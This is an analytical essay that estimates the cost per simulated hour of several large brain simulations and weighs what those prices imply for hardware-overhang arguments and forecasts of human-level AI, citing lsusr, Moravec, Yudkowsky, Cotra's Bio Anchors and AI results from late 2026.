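CerebroSim, the 2026 simulator from Feng and colleagues, reached 100 trillion synapses, again with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons. It used 11.2 million processor cores on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node has a peak speed of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of slower memory.

The computation took 48 to 49 minutes, plus some time spent waiting for messages. Feng and colleagues don't report how much brain time the run covered, so we can't calculate its slowdown or its price per simulated hour. We can estimate the price per hour of computing. One node can do as much arithmetic as 1.8 reference cards and has as much total memory as 7.2, so the 18,432 nodes would cost $66,000 to $265,000 an hour. If the simulation kept up with real time, an hour of brain activity would cost the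 same. If it was as slow as the Fudan run at 7 Hz, a simulated hour would cost $4 million to $17 million.

The machine sustained 24.4 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1% of its peak, again limited by scattered memory access and communication. To stop two processor threads from updating the same neuron at once, programs usually use locks that make one thread wait. CerebroSim avoids the need for locks by assigning each neuron to a single thread. The team also found that keeping the synapses and their index in the fast memory sped up delivery.

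A customer would also have to pay for loading the model. When Feng and colleagues increased the size of the model and the machine together, efficiency stayed at 91% for the simulation itself but fell to 77% with startup and shutdown included. Startup and shutdown would make little difference to a run that lasted days.

### A mouse cortex with branches

The largest detailed simulation is of a mouse's cortex. It has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to an announcement for the Allen Institute (Dueweke 2025). The Seattle institute led the project with the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. The team ran the simulation on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

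Each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of segments. Simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The SUNY circuit, for example, ran 3,600 times slower than real time.

The neurons are simpler than the number of segments suggests. Neulite's *Publication* page, from the simulator's developers, describes them as "perisomatic" models. In such models, the channels that produce spikes are around the cell body. The branches only conduct current, so they can't produce the dendritic spikes that Dettmers considered so important.

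Fugaku has no published rental price comparable to an H100's, but its capacity can be converted into reference cards. The nodes in use could perform about 405 quadrillion FLOP/s, as much as 6,000 cards. Each node can also read about 1 TB/s from memory, a third as much as a card, so matching the nodes' combined bandwidth would take almost 49,000 cards. Matching arithmetic gives a price of $390,000 per simulated hour, and matching bandwidth gives $3.1 million. The better estimate depends on which resource limited the program. The program performed 7.3 quadrillion FLOP/s, less than 2% of what the nodes could do, so arithmetic was probably not the limit, and the higher price may be closer.

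The human neocortex has nearly 1,800 times as many neurons, so scaling the cost in proportion gives $700 million to $5.5 billion an hour. The $2.9 billion from the SUNY circuit falls inside this range. The two projects used different simulators, hardware and models, so the rough match between their estimates is reassuring.

### The prices side by side

The table uses the corrected prices for the Fudan run. The supercomputer prices are conversions into reference cards, not what anybody paid.

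| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Slowdown | Price per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY circuit | 10,000 | 30 million | Up to 700 or more segments | 50 cloud cores | 3,600 | $1,800–$9,000 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of segments | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | Up to 32 | $390,000–$3.1 million |
| Fudan brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | $360,000–$1.1 million |
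| CerebroSim brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | 18,432 LineShine nodes | Not reported | $66,000–$265,000 × slowdown |

The mouse cortex and the Fudan brain cost about the same to run, although the Fudan brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons. Simulating an hour of activity costs at least $180,000 per million neurons in the SUNY circuit, $43,000 to $345,000 in the mouse cortex, and $4 to $13 in the Fudan brain.

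The slowdown column is a poor guide to price. Of the three runs with a known speed, the mouse cortex run came closest to real time, but only because it used a very large machine. Each of its nodes simulated about 60 neurons, while each GPU in the Fudan run simulated 6 million.

### How much of the gap is detail?

Level of detail is by far the largest factor in how much computing power the SUNY circuit and the mouse cortex need. The simulations that Senk and colleagues review are a fair comparison because they also ran on ordinary processor cores. One core could simulate about 1,000 point neurons in real time. The SUNY model needs 18 cores for one neuron, which is 18,000 times as many cores per neuron.

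At one cent per core-hour, simulating 16 billion point neurons on such cores would cost $160,000 an hour, compared with $16 in the column sum. Running a real program with simple neurons therefore accounts for a factor of 10,000 in the gap between $16 and $2.9 billion, and adding the detail accounts for a further factor of 18,000.

We would expect a similar difference just from the operation counts given earlier for each neuron model. By those counts, a neuron with 500 segments takes 8,600 to 86,000 times as many operations as an integrate-and-fire neuron.

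The Fudan run has hardly any of this detail, so it shows what makes up the other factor. If we apply the method of the column sum to the Fudan model, we count one operation for each spike at each synapse, plus perhaps 40 operations per neuron per time step to allow for the four types of synapse. The total is 3.8 quadrillion FLOP/s, or 57 reference cards.

| What the price covers | Price per hour | Increase |
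|---|---|---|
| Column sum, cortex only | $16 | – |
| Arithmetic for the Fudan model at 7 Hz | $114 | 7-fold |
| Enough cards to match the machine's memory | $5,600 | 49-fold |
| The speed the simulation actually reached | $360,000–$610,000 | 65- to 108-fold |

Most of the sevenfold increase comes from updating neurons when they aren't firing, including the 70 billion outside the cortex. The next step is the cost of storing the connections. The last step is the slowdown, which comes from both communication and inefficient code, and their effects are harder to separate.

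### Communication and unoptimised code

CerebroSim provides the best measurement of how much communication slows a simulation. Its way of bundling messages made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than the standard method. A program using the standard method therefore spent 37% to 72% of its time on avoidable communication, including sorting through spikes that a processor didn't need. If the Fudan run wasted a similar share of its time, avoiding that waste would divide its price by roughly 1.6 to 3.6. The saving may be smaller, because the Fudan team had already reduced traffic between GPUs by keeping strongly connected neurons together and sending messages between groups of GPUs through a single forwarding machine.

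That leaves a slowdown of at least 18-fold, partly from waiting for the slowest GPU and partly from scattered memory access. At 7 Hz, the program took 65 milliseconds for each time step. A GPU of the type the team used can read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds if it reads in order. So even a crude program that read every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike had arrived, could in principle finish reading in a quarter of the 65 milliseconds.

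The SUNY benchmark showed that better code can cut the cost of simulating detailed neurons by a factor of 3.6 on the same processors, and larger savings may be possible. Eighteen cores at 2 GHz run 36 billion clock cycles a second. By the earlier operation counts, a neuron with 700 segments needs about 480 million operations a second, and most of the circuit's neurons are simpler than that. The program therefore uses at least 75 clock cycles for each necessary operation, while a modern core can do several operations in one cycle. Some of the extra cycles go to biological detail, since the SUNY neurons have more types of ion channel than the counts allow for, and some are spent waiting for memory.

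It's therefore reasonable to expect the price of running these models to fall by a factor of ten or more on the same hardware. That would bring the Fudan brain down to perhaps $50,000 an hour. But faster software doesn't reduce the memory the model needs. Even if the simulation kept up with real time, the customer would still need the 2,800 cards that hold it, at $5,600 an hour. Regenerating the wiring instead of storing it could reduce the memory. If it saved as much as in CerebroSim's own test, the price would be about $1,200 an hour, for a brain with fixed random connections that can't learn.

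### What the simulated tissue did

None of the simulations run at these prices behaves like an animal or a person. The SUNY circuit produced rhythms like those recorded from living cortex, including fast waves that grow and shrink in time with slow ones. In a comparison with recordings from resting and moving mice, each type of cell responded in about the right way. This is a good result for 10,000 neurons and makes the model useful for studying conditions such as Parkinson's disease. But the circuit doesn't control a limb, and it represents only a tiny part of what a mouse uses to move one.

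The Fudan simulation comes closest to reproducing something a person did. A volunteer in a brain scanner rated each of 18 pleasant pictures from 0 to 10. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model so that its activity tracked the volunteer's scans, then used that activity to predict the ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings and accounted for about 43% of their variation.

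The volunteer's scans may well have already contained the information about how much the volunteer liked each picture, and the simulation may simply have passed it on. Instead of showing the model the pictures, the team fed it activity inferred from those scans, in three pairs of brain regions that included the primary visual cortex. A separate statistical formula, fitted to the volunteer's real brain activity, then turned the model's activity into ratings. The test used only 16 ratings, because the team dropped the first two trials, when the model tracked the scans badly.

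The 86 billion neurons also had little part in the fitting, because the team estimated the settings on a model with 200 million neurons and then used them to fill in the larger one. The small model might have predicted the ratings just as well, at a small fraction of the cost. Wang and Aimone consider the work an important computational milestone, but say that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

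CerebroSim's results are simpler. Feng and colleagues set up one version of the model as a normal resting brain and another as a brain with epilepsy, and the firing in the second was more clustered and less stable. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't seem to match real brain scans. They deliberately left out learning because they think biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change to set the rules for a whole brain.

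The mouse cortex was also at rest. GeekWire quotes Arkhipov as warning that being able to run such a simulation doesn't make it "complete or accurate." He says it lacks neuromodulators, changes in the synapses and detailed sensory input, among other things, and that adding them properly would require much more data than anyone has. He thinks a monkey's brain of 6 billion neurons could already fit on Fugaku, which would mean that the hardware is ahead of the biological data.

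## What would a low hourly price show about when human-level AI arrives?

People who quote a low price for running a brain usually want to argue that human-level AI could arrive suddenly. If a few rented cards can do as much computing as a brain, then human-level AI requires only the right program, not better hardware, and somebody could find that program at any time. Data centres would already have the computers to run it. Forecasters call this situation a hardware overhang.

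Aspden (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that anyone who worked out what the brain does could run the same process on a cheap desktop computer at ten times the speed of a living brain, and at least a thousand times the speed with a proper research budget. The resulting machine might go through human scientific thought from Aristotle to Einstein in a few minutes. Aspden thought it was lucky that nobody knows how the brain works.

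### lsusr's missing algorithm

lsusr, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, made a more detailed version of the argument in 2021, starting with five predictions in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*:

- Neural networks like GPT will never beat human brains in every domain, however much data and hardware they get.
- The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm, which makes much better use of data.
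- A handful of scientific papers could contain the whole algorithm.
- Within ten years of its publication, the algorithm will be running at scale on ordinary chips.
- Within another ten years, a startup will be able to afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest human alive.

When a reader asked how sure lsusr was of these predictions, lsusr answered "at least 10%". Another reader pointed out that the title was backwards, since having more hardware than the algorithms can use is usually called a hardware overhang, and lsusr agreed.

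lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, considered data, hardware, software and theory as possible obstacles to superintelligence, and concluded that the obstacle is theory, because nobody knows how mammalian brains work. lsusr argued that the internet already holds more data than a person's genes and lifetime experience combined, that more hardware won't bring existing algorithms to human level, and that writing the software should be straightforward once somebody knows the mathematics. lsusr thought that a working artificial mouse brain would get us most of the way to superintelligence, and that publishing its algorithm would immediately start a race to build one. lsusr put the chance that a startup could do it on off-the-shelf chips at more than 50%.

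The step about hardware has a gap, because today's hardware might be too slow for a better algorithm even if more hardware wouldn't help existing ones. The price matters to the argument because a reliable estimate that simulating a brain costs $16 an hour would fill this gap. The predictions also use "suddenly" loosely, since they allow up to twenty years between publication and a superhuman startup.

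One reader gave the first prediction a 95% chance of being right and the third 75%, but put the fourth far below 5% and the fifth far below 1%. The reader gave such low odds because a neuron has thousands of synapses, while a transistor connects to perhaps ten others, so a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons still falls well short of the brain.

Another reader, Donald Hobson, didn't see why AI should need the brain's algorithm. Evolution might have happened to produce something very complicated, and people could build something simpler that works. Hobson also thought that either better algorithms on existing hardware or existing algorithms on more hardware could probably lead to superintelligence. lsusr asked which existing algorithms he meant, and Hobson suggested "Possibly GPT3 x 100."

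### What the rent leaves out of an emulation

An emulation needs much more than an algorithm and rented cards. To run a particular person's brain, a customer would also need that person's connectome, the settings of the cells, and the rules by which the connections change.

Electron microscopes can image the wiring in enough detail, but only after someone cuts the brain into 30 to 40 million slices, each 30 nanometres thick. The 2026 essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that imaging a mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 machines. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take around 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion.

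Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to 16–24 times its normal width, which lets ordinary light microscopes resolve synapses. The most advanced version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes exist, but their resolution is too low. Combining their optics with the best tissue preparation would take a projected 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion, but nobody has built that combination yet.

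Software then turns the images into a wiring diagram, and experts correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the corrections took over 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. This kind of labour accounts for most of the $86 trillion that a human connectome would cost at today's prices for mouse connectomes. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. A whole brain would still take nearly 4 billion hours, or a year's work for about two million people. Schons and many of the experts he spoke to expect software to take over almost all of the proofreading soon. On that assumption, he extrapolates from the mouse to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions.

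A scan also destroys the brain, so if the researchers later find that they missed an important protein, they can't go back for it. According to the essay, they will therefore probably scan, emulate and test at least one whole mouse brain first.

Finding the rules of learning is a separate expense. One way to do it is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and read out their molecules. Each neuron gives only one measurement, because reading it destroys it. Nobody knows whether this would take a million measurements or a hundred million. Most differences between people are probably in their wiring rather than in these rules, so the field might have to pay to find the rules only once.

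The table below compares the essay's estimates with the hourly price. The last two columns show how long the same money would pay to run a brain continuously, first at the column sum's price and then at the essay's central price for an emulation.

| One-off expense | Cost | Running time at $16 an hour | Running time at $40,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with electron microscopes | $100 billion | 713,000 years | 285 years |
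| Scan with faster expansion microscopy | $4 billion | 28,500 years | 11 years |
| Cloud storage of the compressed images for a year | $2.4 billion | 17,000 years | 7 years |
| A million measurements of learning | $100 million | 713 years | 3 months |
| A hundred million measurements of learning | $5–10 billion | 36,000–71,000 years | 14–29 years |

At $16 an hour, rent would be a negligible part of the budget for the first emulation. Even at $40,000 an hour, it would take a decade of running the emulation for the rent to equal the cost of the cheaper kind of scan. Lower card prices would therefore do little to bring the first emulation closer.

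### A cortex with the wrong wiring

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made a related objection to the Blue Brain project, which simulated pieces of cortex on an IBM supercomputer. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, he praised the realism of the project's neurons, each with hundreds of compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the project's leader, Henry Markram, assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their fibres touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to this rule, and Seung expected many more. If the wiring is wrong, the simulation will be wrong even if its neurons are realistic.

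The roundworm *C. elegans* has the opposite problem. Its wiring diagram is complete, but Seung pointed out that it didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit, and that good models of the worm's neurons didn't exist. He concluded that a simulation needs both a connectome and a model of each type of neuron. He was fairly hopeful about modeling human neurons, because a human brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, and the same models could be used for everyone. The worm's 300 neurons, by contrast, fall into about 100 types, so nearly every pair of neurons needs its own model.

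The objection still applies to the largest simulations. Schons notes that the Fudan team extrapolated the wiring of its 86 billion neurons from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The team's 3-millimetre cubes average about two million neurons each. A scan can suggest how strongly two cubes are connected, but not which neurons in one connect to which in the other.

### Worms, flies and dates

In 2026 nobody can fully emulate even a worm. BAAIWorm, which the essay names as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, reproduces the worm's basic movements. But its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any individual worm.

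Part of the trouble is that neural activity in a crawling worm is very hard to record. The worm's head is 50 micrometres across and can swing almost twice that distance in a second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Some larger animals are easier to record, so the worm is weaker evidence than critics often suggest.

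Simulation of the fruit fly is further along in some ways. The model of its 140,000 neurons that predicted feeding and grooming matched the activity of real flies reasonably well. But the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, courtship or learning. For the larval zebrafish, a team has recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one animal during behaviour and then scanned the same animal's brain to map its wiring. That work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

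Current methods are far from being able to record every neuron in a human brain. Sampling each one 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. The best optical methods read about a million cells 20 times a second. That is about 20 million readings a second, 860,000 times fewer, and these methods only reach a small patch of tissue near the surface.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that the first human emulation will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave similar estimates of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish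 and probably a few decades for humans.

These dates are for a generic brain built from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person's brain. They deserve some scepticism because earlier predictions failed, such as Markram's promise in 2009 of a simulated human brain within ten years.

Human-level AI might speed up the development of brain emulation, but chemical processes would still limit how fast some steps could go. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. The essay allows 3 to 12 months to work out the rules of learning, 2 to 4 months to test them on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human, mostly one after another. It concludes that emulation would probably arrive at least a year after human-level AI. If so, emulation can't be how human-level AI first arrives, and we can't use the price of running an emulation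 to predict when it will.

### Enough hardware to run a program, but not to find it

A program that is only functionally equivalent to a brain doesn't need a scan, so the hardware-overhang argument is much stronger for AI in general, but it still doesn't account for the difficulty of writing the program. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, given the right software, but warned that this did not imply AI as capable as the brain "anytime soon". His estimate assumes that an efficient program already exists, and he didn't try to say how hard it would be to write one.

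In machine learning, finding the program takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, enough to classify a billion pictures. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself.

lsusr treats hardware and theory as separate limits, but training lets developers substitute one for the other. Carlsmith describes it as a way to turn computing and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Hardware can therefore be cheap enough to run a human-level program and still too expensive to find one. People who say that "only the algorithm" is missing may be leaving out most of the computing.

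A brain that did 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 8 × 10²³ in 25 years, which would cost $6.6 million on reference cards. If a program could learn as efficiently as a person does, many companies could afford to train one. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* quotes an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 60 times as many. So lsusr was probably right that current methods learn less efficiently than people do, but those methods might still reach human-level AI.

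### Moravec's dates

Hans Moravec made the best-known forecast of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain does 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. He knew that AI would also need software, but thought that growth in computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

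Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s. In 2010, AI programs still had trouble telling cats from dogs in photographs.

Moravec later raised his estimate for the brain to the 100 million MIPS that Grace priced, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. This was a good hardware forecast, since the gaming card Byrnes had in mind supplies nearly three times the FLOP/s that Grace derived from Moravec's number. It also looks like a much better AI forecast than the first one, although the leading AI models run in data centres and gained their abilities from training runs that no cheap machine could have carried out.

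Dating the arrival of human-level AI this way also requires deciding how much of the brain's detail matters. Grace used the falling price of computing to estimate when a simulation could compete with a person paid $100 an hour, and got dates between 2027 and 2055. The 28-year spread comes entirely from which of Sandberg and Bostrom's three main levels of detail is assumed.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

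In 2021 the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this style of forecasting fails even with more precise numbers. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power it takes to build AI with that knowledge. Moravec could graph the available computing power, but nobody can graph the other two, and the forecast fails if either is unknown.

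Yudkowsky argued that predicting when human-level AI will arrive from the brain's computing power is like predicting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently, and that predictions based on computing power seem reasonable only because we know so little about how either would use it.

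He was confident that a good enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses, because chips can do billions of sequential steps a second and neurons only a couple of hundred. So he accepted much of the hardware-overhang argument, but he rejected the idea that anyone could use it to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra addressed Carlsmith's objection by estimating how much computing it would take to *train* a human-level AI. She averaged several guesses based on biology, including the computing a brain does and the total done by all animal brains during evolution. Allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms, she estimated that AI companies would be able to afford that much in the early 2050s.

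Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He argued that researchers look for cheaper routes, so if the known route to human-level AI took until 2050, somebody would find another one before then.

### The best reply to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was directed at assumptions the report didn't make. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended a more modest use of the method. A brain-based estimate might show that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive after a certain date, even if it can't show exactly when it will arrive.

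The stronger reply, based on what had happened since, came a little over four years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Scott Alexander argued that most of Cotra's method had worked. AI had improved fairly smoothly and measurably with computing power, and Cotra had roughly predicted the enormous spending on data centres. Her big mistake was about algorithms. She and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected the computing needed for a given result to shrink by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but it shrank by a factor of 3. This and other changes meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

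Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model and had based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition. Alexander concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, though the reason was faster progress with deep learning, not a replacement for it.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* answers that one replacement did arrive. Since 2024, models have been able to improve their answers by computing for longer before they respond. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier GPT models used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Alexander considers the change too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. The two sides can't settle this without a definition of "paradigm shift", but the critics have a point, because Cotra's quantities didn't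 include the change.

The critics also object to the evolutionary estimate, which attributes more than 90% of the computing to nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme estimates cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that a method which produces such a number gives little reason to trust its other estimates.

Alexander makes the stronger case about forecasting from trends in computing. But his defence does little to support forecasts from brains, because in a model like Cotra's the brain estimate has surprisingly little effect on the date. If effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, and the computing needed for training is proportional to the computing needed for running, then a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about a year. The gap between $16 and $40,000 an hour is a factor of 2,500, which moves the date by a little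 over three years. Most of the uncertainty is about what to train, how to train it and how much computing that takes for each unit of brain.

### What AI could do by late 2026

By late 2026, the leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project judged that AI could not yet replace the best human AI researchers but probably would be able to in 2027.

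None of these models emulates a brain, and nobody had to discover the brain's learning algorithm to build them. lsusr's first prediction could still be technically right, because it requires only that such networks fail to win in some domain. But the larger claim, that progress depended on a theory of mammalian brains, looks wrong. Hobson's "GPT3 x 100" was a much better guess. GPT-5's training used a few hundred times as much computing as GPT-3's, and together with better algorithms, that was enough for the model to do a great deal of skilled work.

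This gives some support to the people who said that brain-scale hardware was enough. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. The sizes of the newest models are mostly secret, but the essay's figure of 8 to 16 H100s for one copy of a leading model would cost $16 to $32 an hour on reference cards, which is the price the column sum gives for a cortex. The match is a coincidence, and one copy answers many requests at once. Still, hardware at tens of dollars an hour can run a program that does skilled intellectual work, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted in 2015.

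It also supports the people who thought brain comparisons were irrelevant. Supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's computing estimate for about two decades before such programs existed. In the meantime, more computing became available for training, and the methods for using it improved. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Nobody could have predicted the pace of that progress by counting synapses.

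So the brain was a decent guide to how much hardware a capable AI would need to run, but it didn't help much in predicting when somebody would build one. The overhang argument relies on hardware for that second prediction. AI also got better through a long series of improvements to training, each of which needed a lot of hardware to develop and test, rather than in a jump when the missing idea appeared, as the argument implies.

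### The price of a memo

The essay compares prices using the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. A person might take about three hours, and the essay assumes $200 an hour for a senior professional. A leading AI model needs about 3,000 tokens for the memo, at an assumed $10 to $30 per million tokens. The last column applies the same hourly rates to the physics problems above, which Chandra and colleagues say would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It assumes eight hours.

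| Who does the work | Price per hour | Memo | Physics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, essay's central estimate | $40,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| Emulation at five times life speed | $8,000 per simulated hour | $24,000 | $64,000 |
| Human professional | $200 | $600 | $1,600 |
| Cortex at the column sum's price | $16 | $48 | $128 |
| AI model | – | 3–9 cents | under $3 |

The emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as the professional. The AI model costs thousands of times less than the professional for the memo and at least several hundred times less for the physics problem. The physics figure is more reliable because it is an average from real tests. The memo price is probably too low, since a model may read sources and write several drafts before it produces its 3,000 tokens. If it used 100 times as many tokens, the memo would cost $3 to $9, still a small fraction of the professional's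 fee. Somebody would also have to check the result, and an hour of a professional's time would cost far more than the model.

The fourth row is the most relevant to the original claim. If the column sum were right and somebody had the program, a simulated cortex would cost over 90% less than the professional, but still several times as much as a current AI model. Employers would have little reason to rent one for ordinary intellectual work, even at the lowest price anyone has seriously suggested. The essay concludes that an emulation would be worth paying for only where somebody specifically needs a human, for example for a particular person's judgement or values.

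### How many copies could run at once

We would learn much more from a low price about what happens after human-level AI arrives than about when it arrives. The essay cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The number of copies of the AI that could run on them depends on how many H100s each copy needs.

| Program | Cards per copy | Copies on all the world's cards | Copies on 1% of them |
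|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, essay's central estimate | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Leading AI model | 16 | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| Brain at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 15 | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| Cortex at the column sum's price | 8 | 5 million | 50,000 |

If a human-level program needed 20,000 cards, its owners could run only a few copies at first, and its effects would spread slowly as factories made more chips. If it needed eight, a company with 1% of the world's cards could have 50,000 simulated workers within days of finishing the first one. Cheap hardware doesn't bring the discovery forward by much, but the overhang argument is right that it would leave very little time between the first copy and mass deployment.
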